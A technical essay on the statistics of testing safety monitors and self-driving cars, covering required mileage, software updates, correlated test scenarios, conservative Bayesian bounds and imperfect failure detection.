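In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and detects every wrong answer. They also reject a common reading of their 1993 paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

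### Self-driving fleets

The best-known calculation for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the research organization RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive before their safety could be compared with that of human drivers. They used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
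|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row gives the zero-miss bound. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

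The distances in the other rows are much longer because many deaths must occur first. An estimate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better car about 99, and a shorter distance would not be enough to distinguish the two rates reliably. For a car that is only 5% better, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

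Kalra and Paddock's comparison uses the normal approximation, which is tolerable for about 100 deaths but fails for a much safer car. For a car that is 80% better than humans, their formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a car that causes no deaths needs 275 million. With exact bounds, a test that gives this car an 80% chance of passing must allow two deaths and takes about 580 million miles.

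The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017) argues against requiring proof that a self-driving car is better than a human before allowing it on the road. Society licenses teenagers after a basic test and withdraws the licence if they prove dangerous. A self-driving car could likewise start on a trial basis after simulation and supervised driving, and its operator could withdraw it if it had too many accidents.

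This shifts the burden of proof, but testing still requires a lot of driving. Showing that a car has at most twice the death rate of human drivers would take 137 million miles without a death, and a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Withdrawing cars after accidents works well against very dangerous ones, because a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause a death about every 9 million miles. But a car slightly worse than the limit could operate for years before the difference showed.

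Fleets have since grown to the size that Kalra and Paddock considered out of reach. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its total through March was just over 220 million, so it now drives about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could cover RAND's 275 million miles in around 16 months.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had on comparable streets. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Three of these serious crashes over that distance give a 95% upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 21. This is strong evidence about the fleet as a whole, and it agrees with Kalra and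 Paddock's finding that injuries take far less driving to assess than deaths.

For deaths alone, Waymo still does not have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths on average, so even a record without any would fall just short of 95% confidence. (Waymo advises against using a national average, because crash rates differ so much from place to place.)

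The fleet's mileage is also close to the 300 million miles that the example requires. But a crash record cannot replace the example's test, because it doesn't show how many hazards occurred or how many a monitor missed. It also comes too late to inform the first decision to let the cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check after the fact and uses a separate safety review to decide whether to release new software.

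### What a software update does to the total

Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software and hardware. It explains that separating them would leave too little data for each version, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine data from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, but engineers need more than pooled data to know whether the current version is safe.

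Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a missed hazard, using 20 versions for 15 million miles each. The upper bound of one missed hazard per 100 million miles applies to the average rate of the 20 versions. For the newest version alone, the bound is 3.0 divided by 15 million, or 20 missed hazards per 100 million miles. A serious fault introduced in the last update could easily have gone unnoticed.

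A fleet as large as Waymo's drives 15 million miles in less than four weeks. To drive 300 million miles on one software version, it would have to go about 75 weeks without an update. The cities and vehicles also change. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless operation in four more cities and had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle model.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that new versions closely resemble old ones, so earlier testing still matters. How much it matters depends on how large an increase in the rate of missed hazards engineers can rule out. If they can show that an update at most doubled the rate, each old mile counts as half a mile. If they can show that ten updates in a row each raised the rate by at most 10%, each mile driven before the first update counts as 0.39 miles (1/1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). If they can't limit the increase,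 old miles can't contribute to a strict bound.

Limits like these are hard to justify for machine learning. A programmer who edits conventional software can document what changed, and a reviewer can focus on that part. Further training changes a neural network's parameters without producing a similar description.

### Measuring the two rates separately

Monitors seem to reduce the amount of driving required. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes them as a common way to limit how much of a system engineers have to trust. If the monitor stays the same, engineers could measure its miss rate once. After each controller update, they would only need to measure the hazard rate again and multiply the two rates.

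The hazard rate is easy to measure because hazards are much more common than missed hazards. In 1 million miles, the example car meets about 100 hazards. The 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is then 1.18 per 10,000 miles, only 18% above the true value.

Bounding the miss rate requires the most driving. If the 30,000 hazards needed have to come from ordinary driving, collecting them takes 300 million miles, the same as testing the rate of missed hazards directly. A different controller would not change this distance. If it produced hazards a tenth as often, the monitor would only need a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Testing that takes 3,000 hazards, but at one per 100,000 miles, collecting them would still take 300 million miles.

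Multiplying two upper bounds even adds a little to the total driving required, because either bound may be too low. To have 95% confidence in the product, engineers can allow each bound a 2.5% risk of error. With 100 observed hazards, the bound on the hazard rate is then 1.22 per 10,000 miles. The miss rate must therefore be at most 1 in 12,200, which takes about 45,000 hazards to show.

The reduction in driving comes entirely from creating hazards on purpose, on a test track or in simulation. Engineers would then need 1 million miles of driving and 45,000 staged hazards instead of 300 million miles. The staged hazards must resemble the ones this controller gets into on the road and occur in the same proportions.

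It would be a worse mistake to measure how often each component fails in ordinary driving and multiply the rates, because this assumes the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli warned against doing this for aircraft that run several versions of a program and choose an output by vote. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

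Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Fog or an oddly shaped obstacle can likewise make both a monitor and a controller fail, even if they have different sensors and software.

### How the controller affects the miss rate

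A miss rate applies only to the combination of monitor and controller that was tested, even if it was measured correctly and on real hazards. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) reflects this in its definition of a monitor's "safety gain", which compares the safety of the same system with and without the monitor. The gain is negative if the monitor makes the system less safe.

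The reason is that a monitor handles some hazards better than others. Its overall miss rate is an average over the kinds of hazard it meets, weighted by how common each kind is, and the controller largely determines those weights. Terrosi and colleagues take this point from Popov and Strigini's earlier analysis of two-part systems, *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010).

In the running example, suppose the monitor misses 1 in 100,000 routine hazards, such as a car braking ahead, but 1 in 100 difficult ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The table compares three controllers, each paired with this monitor.

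| Per 100 million miles | Original controller | Fewer routine hazards | Fewer routine but more difficult hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine hazards | 9,950 | 995 | 995 |
| Difficult hazards | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Missed hazards | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| Miss rate | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 900 |

An update that removes 90% of the routine hazards makes the monitor's miss rate eight times higher. The car is still slightly safer, because the monitor misses fewer hazards in total. But engineers who multiplied the new hazard rate by the old miss rate would expect only 0.06 missed hazards per 100 million miles, about an eighth of the true number.

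If the update also makes the car drive more boldly past parked vans, it can more than double the number of difficult hazards. The car then exceeds its limit of one missed hazard per 100 million miles, even though the controller on its own gets into danger almost nine times less often. So when coverage falls and the monitor is unchanged, the car becomes less safe only if the controller produces more of some kind of hazard that the monitor handles badly.

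### An experiment with five versions of a controller

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, to train a controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They saved five versions of the controller, C1 to C5, and ran each with the same monitor.

For the test, they planned 150 trips through a simulated city, each from a different starting point and through 15 randomly chosen places. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. In three other settings, they doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both. They ran each trip in all four traffic settings with four random seeds, making 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios.

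Each controller drove all 2,400 trips, first alone and then in a replay with the monitor. If the researchers had instead restarted each trip with the monitor on, an unnecessary stop early in the trip could have kept the car from reaching the hazard.

Training did not always reduce coverage. From C1 to C2, the controller's own crash rate in default traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre, while coverage stayed at 0.76. C5 was the safest controller in every setting when it drove alone. The table compares it with C2, the next safest in most settings.

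| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 and C5 | Coverage, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 and C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 and 0.29 | 0.76 and 0.57 | 0.120 and 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 and 0.32 | 0.73 and 0.54 | 0.130 and 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 and 0.51 | 0.75 and 0.60 | 0.173 and 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 and 0.55 | 0.74 and 0.60 | 0.192 and 0.220 |

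With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but the complete car crashed 18% more often with C5 than with C2. C2 had more accidents of the sort that the monitor could prevent. Averaged over all four settings, the complete car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with C5. Multiplying the crash rate of C5 alone by the miss rate measured with C2 would have given 0.107, 39% too low.

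Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop in coverage. Each setting had 600 trips per controller, and a trip ended at its first crash, so each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes. The standard error is at least 2 percentage points, but coverage dropped by 19 points in default traffic and by almost as much in the other settings.

The evidence that the complete car became less safe is weaker. The 4% difference in default traffic could well be due to chance, since the miss rates of both controllers are uncertain by at least 5%. The difference has the same sign in all four settings, which makes chance less plausible. However, the settings share trip plans, so they are not four separate experiments.

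Terrosi and colleagues used an immature car and a monitor that could never cause a crash, and they counted a scrape against a fence the same as a collision with pedestrians. They also trained only one network, and they propose repeating the training to see how often coverage falls. They conclude that such "nasty surprises" are possible and that safety arguments must not rely on their being rare, but they do not claim that they are common.

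The experiment still refutes the general argument for measuring the two rates separately, because one counterexample is enough. A very low miss rate can also rise by a larger factor than the one in the simulation. That rate less than doubled, from 24% to 43%, and could have risen at most about fourfold, to 100%. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 could in principle rise by a factor of thousands if the controller came to produce mostly difficult hazards.

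### The cost of testing again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which they call much more onerous than assessing the two separately. For the example car, a complete reassessment requires another 300 million miles of driving per update. Simulating those miles on 1,000 simulators running at normal speed would take 250 days, probably longer than the update would stay in service. Simulators that concentrate on dangerous situations can be faster.

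Measuring the mix of hazards a new controller meets takes more driving than measuring the hazard rate, because the hazards that cause most of the misses can be rare. With the original controller in the example, only 1 in 200 hazards is difficult, yet difficult hazards account for more than 80% of the misses. A sample of 100 hazards has a 61% chance of containing none of them. With the bolder controller, 1 million miles would produce about 11 hazards, with a 30% chance that none was difficult. Staging 30,000 hazards in the proportions seen during those miles could therefore leave out the difficult ones entirely.

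Engineers can avoid measuring the mix of hazards by requiring the monitor to meet the limit for each kind separately. If its miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 for every kind, the same holds for any mixture. With ten kinds, this takes 30,000 staged hazards of each, or 300,000 in total. The confidence remains 95% without any correction for running ten tests, because the monitor has to pass all of them, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for a kind of hazard it misses too often.

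The result would remain valid after an update that only changed how common the ten kinds are. However, the monitor in the example would fail the tests because it misses 1 in 100 difficult hazards, even though it is good enough for the original controller. The list of kinds must also be complete, because the 300,000 tests provide no bound for any unlisted situation that the next version of the controller gets into. The hazards within each kind must be similar enough that the controller cannot change the mix of easy and hard ones. For example, pedestrians who step out from behind a van at 20 feet and at 60 feet may need to count as two kinds.

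## Test scenarios that are not independent

The first assumption behind the zero-miss bound is that the tests are independent, and test programmes for monitors often violate it. Engineers cut dozens of clips from one recorded drive, or use a simulator to generate thousands of variants of one scene, so many passes may come from only a few different situations.

Researchers have long raised this concern about software testing. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) noted that practical situations could easily violate the assumption of independence, and that much of the literature on software reliability did not seriously address this problem.

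### Why tests resemble one another

One reason test scenarios are not independent is that driving conditions persist. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two time scales. A gust of rain, a low sun or a poorly reflecting object disturbs a sensor for a few seconds, so one error tends to follow another. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the error rate throughout. A dirty lens or a misaligned sensor may also affect the detection of every hazard in one drive.

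Berk and colleagues allow for weather by dividing the test time in proportion to real conditions, for example 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow. This gives the right average error rate. But if all the snow comes from one storm, the snowy hours still resemble one another.

The software itself can also make failures cluster. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, gives evidence that the inputs on which a program fails often form connected regions, which he calls "blob" defects. In a real-time system, each input is usually close to the one before, so the inputs may stay outside such a region for a long time and, once they enter it, remain inside for a while. If the inputs follow a random walk, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows. A long run without failures may then mean only that the inputs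 are far from the region.

Simulated scenarios resemble one another because of the way engineers generate them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish logical scenarios, which give a range for each parameter, from concrete scenarios, which give each parameter a single value. For example, "a car cuts in 5 to 50 metres ahead" is a logical scenario, and a cut-in at 20 metres is one of its concrete versions.

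If engineers draw each hazard separately and at random from the operating conditions, the tests are independent, even if many of them turn out to be similar, such as cut-ins. Tests become dependent when engineers first pick a drive or a logical scenario and then take many tests from it.

This is acceptable if the logical scenarios form a complete list and engineers test each one separately, as with the ten kinds of hazard in the previous section. If the list is only a sample from a much larger set, testing more variants of the listed scenarios provides no information about the others.

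### The effective number of tests

Suppose engineers cut m clips from each drive, each clip showing one hazard. Let p be the miss rate and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of any two clips from the same drive. The number of misses in a drive then has the variance

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance for independent clips. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from the same household or neighbourhood. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective number of tests.

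For example, 10,000 clips from 200 drives, with 50 clips per drive and ρ = 0.2, have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so they carry about as much information as 930 independent tests. If the monitor misses nothing, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3.0/930, or about 0.003, instead of the 0.0003 that 10,000 independent tests would give.

When misses are rare, a correlation of 0.2 means they are strongly clustered. Berk and colleagues show that, for two sensors on the same car, the correlation is approximately the probability that the second sensor fails when the first one has. The same algebra applies to two clips from one drive. If the monitor misses one clip, it has about a 20% chance of missing each of the other 49, which gives about ten further misses on average. The design effect of 10.8 is the average number of misses in the drive that contains a randomly chosen miss.

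The test in the running example requires 30,000 independent hazards without a miss. With 50 clips per drive and ρ = 0.2, the requirement rises to 324,000 clips from 6,480 drives.

Adding more clips from the same drives hardly helps, because the effective number of tests per drive approaches 1/ρ as m grows, which is five in this example. A simulator that generates 300 variants of each of 100 sampled logical scenarios also produces 30,000 hazards, but with ρ = 0.2 they are equivalent to only about 490 independent tests. Even a million variants of each scenario would be equivalent to no more than 500 independent tests.

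### What the design effect leaves out

The design effect is a formula for variance, but a zero-miss test depends on the probability of seeing no misses. Two monitors with the same miss rate and correlation can have quite different chances of passing. The table shows three ways misses could be spread over the 200 drives, all with a correlation of 0.2.

| How misses are spread | Effective number for a zero-miss test | 95% bound |
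|---|---|---|
| A drive has either no misses or 10 to 11 | 930 | 0.0032 |
| The miss rate varies from drive to drive (beta-binomial model) | 2,180 | 0.0014 |
| 80% of misses are isolated, and the rest occur in drives where the monitor misses every clip | 8,040 | 0.0004 |

Berk and colleagues use the beta-binomial model for redundant sensors, which assumes that each group of outcomes has its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For rare misses, no pattern with this correlation can reduce the effective number noticeably below 930, so the design effect is a safe choice if ρ is right.

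Estimating ρ is harder. If the monitor has missed nothing, every outcome is the same, so the data can't show whether misses would cluster. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends calculating confidence intervals from an effective sample size. After a test with no misses, the effective sample size has to be based on an assumption or on other data.

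A cautious assessor can count drives instead of clips. If none of the 200 drives contains a miss, the 95% upper bound on the share of drives with at least one miss is 3.0/200, or 1.5%. The average miss rate per clip cannot exceed this share, so 1.5% is also a valid bound on the miss rate, whatever the correlation within a drive. This bound is about five times the one from the design effect and 50 times the one that assumes independent clips.

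Even this assumes that the drives are independent. If four cars made all 200 drives, a fault in the sensor mounting of one car could affect 50 of them. The most cautious analysis would then count only four independent samples, which gives a useless bound of 53%. Engineers therefore have to decide which shared causes could plausibly produce misses and make sure the test includes many independent examples of each.

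### When one miss makes the next more likely

The design effect treats all clips from a drive alike, regardless of their order. When tests follow one another, the previous outcome may be the most informative. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. It has two parameters:

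- x is the miss rate, averaged over a long sequence of tests.
- λ is the probability that a miss follows a miss.

We can calculate the probability that a miss follows a success from the miss rate x and the probability λ that a miss follows another miss. In the long run, sequences of misses start as often as they end. A share x(1 − λ) of tests are misses followed by a success, so the same share must be successes followed by a miss. Since successes make up a share 1 − x of all tests, the probability of a miss after a success is x(1 − λ)/(1 − x).

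To pass a zero-miss test, the monitor must succeed in the first test and then go from success to success n − 1 times. The probability of this is

(1 − x) × [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹,

or about e^(−nx(1 − λ)) for a small miss rate. Setting it to 5% gives n = 3.0/(x(1 − λ)). The next table applies this to the example's limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average number of misses in a row | Tests needed without a miss |
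|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent tests) | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | unlimited | no number is enough |

At λ = 0.9, misses come in runs of ten on average. For the same miss rate, the monitor therefore starts a run only a tenth as often, and engineers need ten times as many tests to have the same chance of seeing one. (The variance of the number of misses grows 19-fold, so in this case too a variance formula is more cautious than a zero-miss test requires.)

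At λ = 1, the monitor misses either every hazard in the test or none of them. If its miss rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing, however long the test lasts. Salako and Zhao point out that in this case further tests without a failure add nothing to an assessor's confidence.

λ depends partly on how much time separates the tests. The example car meets a hazard about once every 200 hours of driving, so any rain or low sun at one hazard has passed by the next. Only lasting causes, such as a misaligned sensor, can affect both outcomes. If engineers stage 50 hazards on a test track in one afternoon, they all share the same weather and light. Outcomes in a test can therefore depend on one another much more than those in real operation.

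Counting several erroneous sensor readings in a row as one miss removes the dependence between those errors. Berk and colleagues do this, partly because driver assistance systems usually react only to information that persists over several readings. If such misses are rare, the numbers of them in separate long periods are approximately independent. Counting missed hazards instead of missed camera frames has the same advantage.

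Salako and Zhao note that in the Klotz model, each outcome depends only on the previous one, and the strength of that dependence never changes. The model therefore cannot represent a seasonal pattern or a software update that introduces a fault.

### Doubt about independence

Nobody can measure λ for a monitor that has never missed anything. Salako and Zhao therefore ask the assessor for the probability of positive dependence, where a failure on one test makes failure on the next more likely, and the probability of negative dependence, where it makes failure on the next less likely. The remaining probability goes to independence. Negative dependence could arise if testers alternated hard and easy demands.

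More than one prior is consistent with these statements about the assessor's beliefs, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. They report the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give.

Their first application is a nuclear protection system with the same limit as the example, 1 in 10,000. They consider three assessors who start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets that limit. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence.

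Doubts about independence make little difference at first. As tests without a failure accumulate, an assessor who is certain of independence becomes ever more confident, while a doubtful assessor's lowest justified confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. Salako and Zhao prove that in this setting it eventually falls to zero for any non-zero probability of positive dependence.

A second paper explains this with a simpler set of beliefs. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao no longer ask for a complete prior on the failure probability. The assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the system meets a strict engineering goal ε. Let b be the limit that the system must meet, and φ the probability of positive dependence. For small failure probabilities, the lowest confidence in the limit after n tests without a failure is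 then approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−bn) + φ].

The three terms in the denominator represent three possible explanations of the clean record: the system is good, the system is inadequate but lucky, or the tests are so dependent that a failure was never likely to show up. A long clean record quickly makes luck implausible. Even a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably fail at least once in a million independent tests, so as the clean record grows, dependence between the tests eventually becomes the only plausible explanation.

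The table applies the formula to an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, as in one of Salako and Zhao's examples. The 5% probability of positive dependence is illustrative. In the last column, the assessor is 75% confident that the system has no faults.

| Tests without a failure | Independence certain | 5% probability of positive dependence | The same 5%, but the system may have no faults |
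|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

The fall in the third column is understandable, because if a monitor passes a million tests when even a good one should have missed about ten, engineers have reason to suspect the tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may have been too easy, the method of generating them may have left out the inputs on which the system fails, or failures may have gone unnoticed.

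However, these figures are worst cases and do not predict what a reasonable assessor would believe. The third column assumes that a good system has a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. An assessor who considered much lower probabilities plausible would lose confidence later and more slowly. In the first paper, the least favourable prior also changes with the number of tests, so its curves do not show how any one person's opinion would change over time.

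Confidence does not fall in this way if the system may be faultless, because a faultless system would pass any number of tests, whether or not they are independent. Salako and Zhao consider this possibility realistic for simple nuclear protection systems and work through a case with 70% prior confidence that there are no faults. But confidence then levels off at about θ/(θ + φ), where φ is the probability of positive dependence, however many more tests of the same kind the system passes. With θ = 75%, an assessor can reach 95% confidence only if φ is below about 3.9%, and 99% confidence only if φ is below about 0.8%.

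### When assuming independence is harmless

Doubts about negative dependence hardly matter if the tests produce no failures. Negatively dependent outcomes would alternate between success and failure more often than independent ones, so a long run of tests without a failure is evidence against negative dependence. Assuming independence also does little harm if positive dependence is very improbable, especially if the system may be faultless.

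How much doubt about independence is tolerable depends on the claim. Salako and Zhao calculate 99% bounds for a system that has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are certainly independent, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a system that may be faultless and 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for one that cannot be faultless and has an engineering goal of 1 in 100,000. In the second case, a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively dependent raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. A 99% bound leaves out only 1% of the probability, and the possibility of dependence, which no amount of testing can refute, takes up much of that 1%.

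An assessor therefore needs a specific argument that test scenarios are independent. The nuclear device discussed earlier under test premises resets its memory after every shutdown command, which is a reason to think the software's internal state does not link one demand to the next. Successive demands could still share a cause in the plant.

Self-driving cars are a harder case because their software relies on machine learning, so Salako and Zhao do not allow for the possibility that it is faultless. They treat each mile as a test and ask whether the probability of a fatal event is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, roughly the rate for human drivers. The engineering goal is 100 times stricter. As miles accumulate without a fatal event, the lowest justified confidence again rises and then falls.

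Confidence in a low failure rate can eventually approach certainty if a few fatal events occur. If outcomes were perfectly dependent, a car would fail on every mile or on none. One failure between long periods of success rules this out, so later successful miles count as evidence for a low failure rate.

Each failure greatly increases the number of miles required, and failures on consecutive miles increase it further. If the failures are isolated and the initial probability of positive dependence is at least as high as the confidence in the engineering goal, the worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how far the cars drive.

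### Correlated tests in model release decisions

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, October 2026) found an even larger effect of correlation, but it answers a different question. It considers a developer who has many candidate versions of a machine learning model and releases those that pass every test in an automated set. In the main example, there are 1,000 unacceptable candidates for every 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and an acceptable one has a 5% chance of failing it. The developer wants 99% of the released candidates to be acceptable.

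| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Similar tests tend to miss the same flaws, so each additional test removes few of the remaining bad candidates. Each test also removes some good candidates, and with 5,182 tests the developer rejects nine out of ten of the good ones.

Pollanen asks whether a candidate that passes is acceptable, given how many candidates are bad, whereas a zero-miss test is used to estimate how often one monitor misses hazards. The increase from 8 tests to 5,182 depends on the mix of candidates and the tests' error rates, so engineers cannot use it as a correction factor for a monitor's test results.

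Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on every test, and the candidate passes if the score is above a threshold. The latent correlation is between these scores, and it differs from the correlation between pass/fail outcomes. If passing and failing are equally likely, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only one third between outcomes.

In Pollanen's model, 5,182 tests with a correlation of one third can replace 8 independent ones. The design effect would mislead the developer here, because it gives any number of such tests an effective number below three, which suggests that no number of them would be enough. Pollanen notes that a single effective number generally cannot describe both how many bad candidates pass and how many good ones do.

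His results support measuring dependence instead of guessing it. In another example, a developer runs 12 tests on 500 candidates, 10 of which are acceptable. On average, about 0.4 unacceptable candidates pass all 12 tests if the latent correlation is 0.2, but about 4.3 pass if it is actually 0.4.

### More drives and fewer repeats

The most reliable remedy is to spread the same number of clips over more drives. The table shows the effect for 10,000 clips without a miss and a correlation of 0.2 within each drive.

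| Drives | Clips per drive | Effective number of tests | 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 930 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,600 | 0.0008 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5,600 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0003 |

Taking several clips from each drive can be cheaper than taking one, because a new drive costs more than another clip from an old one. If a drive costs c times as much as preparing and testing a clip, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same drive, the cheapest number of clips per drive is the square root of c(1 − ρ)/ρ. For c = 25 and ρ = 0.2, this is 10. An effective sample size of 30,000 then costs as much as preparing and testing 294,000 clips, compared with 486,000 for 50 clips per drive and 780,000 for one.

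The drives should also differ in whatever might cause several misses together, such as the car, its sensors, the road, the season and the time of day. Restarting the monitor between staged hazards prevents data it stored during one from affecting its response to the next. If the monitor runs without restarts in real use, it needs a separate test for faults that build up over time.

In simulation, engineers can choose variants that are far apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, with a test of basic driving skills. They describe a cut-in by the other car's initial distance and relative speed. They assume that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, so each pass covers a range of similar cases, and this range is smaller when the case is more dangerous. They leave out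 cases that are trivial or in which no vehicle could avoid a collision.

Under this approach, as with the design effect, near-copies of a passed test add little. But the resulting confidence also covers untested cases. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume with probability one that a passed case has no hidden failure in its neighbourhood, so part of the confidence comes from this assumption. A neural network might fail in a small region between two passed cases. The method is useful for spreading tests over a scenario, but it does not bound a miss rate as low as 1 in 10,000 unless engineers have separate evidence for the size of the neighbourhoods.

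To estimate the correlation without any misses, engineers can use near misses, such as hazards where the monitor braked in time but with less than half a second to spare. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 clips are near misses and that they all come from 20 drives, with 10 in each. Another clip from the same drive as a near miss then has a 9 in 49, or 18%, chance of being one too, compared with 2% for clips in general. The correlation is

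(0.184 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.17.

This gives a design effect of 9.2 and an effective sample size of about 1,090. The estimate is rough because the near misses come from only 20 drives.

Misses may also cluster differently from near misses. In a model with hidden scores like Pollanen's, the correlation between outcomes shrinks as failures get rarer, so near misses would overstate the correlation between misses. But a failed sensor can make the monitor miss every hazard until someone repairs it, without causing any near misses first. Engineers can repeat the calculation with stricter definitions of a near miss, such as 0.3 and 0.1 seconds to spare. If the correlation rises as the margin shrinks, they should plan for a higher value than any they measured, or count only the drives.

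## Unnoticed misses and tests that do not match real operation

Even 30,000 independent hazards without a recorded miss are not enough for the example monitor if some of its misses went unnoticed. Suppose that engineers recognise only a share s of the misses. Each hazard then leads to a recorded miss with probability s·p instead of p, and the probability of recording none in n hazards is (1 − sp)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

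p = 3.0/(n·s).

If engineers recognise half of all misses, 30,000 hazards without a recorded miss support a miss rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need 60,000 hazards without a recorded miss, or 300,000 if they recognised only a tenth of the misses.

Here n includes hazards that nobody recognised. Engineers know n on a test track, where they stage every hazard themselves, but on the road they can count only the hazards they recognise. If they overlook hazards equally often whether or not the monitor responds, the recognised hazards are still a fair sample and the bound remains valid. If they are more likely to overlook hazards that the monitor misses, the bound is too low.

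In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a response was correct. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states that the standard calculation needs a perfect oracle, which reports a failure if and only if there was one. Nuclear protection systems come close to this because every simulated plant incident should shut the reactor down, so testers can easily tell whether the system responded correctly (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). Sizewell B's protection system went through 5,000 such demands to support its claim of a 10⁻³ probability of failure per demand. Responses are harder to check for a car on the road, because someone has to find out where every obstacle was.

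Doubt about the oracle also limits how confident an assessor can become. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that testers who overlook some failures may still be able to establish very low failure rates, but not necessarily with high confidence unless they make very strong assumptions about the oracle. Ammann and colleagues thought these assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

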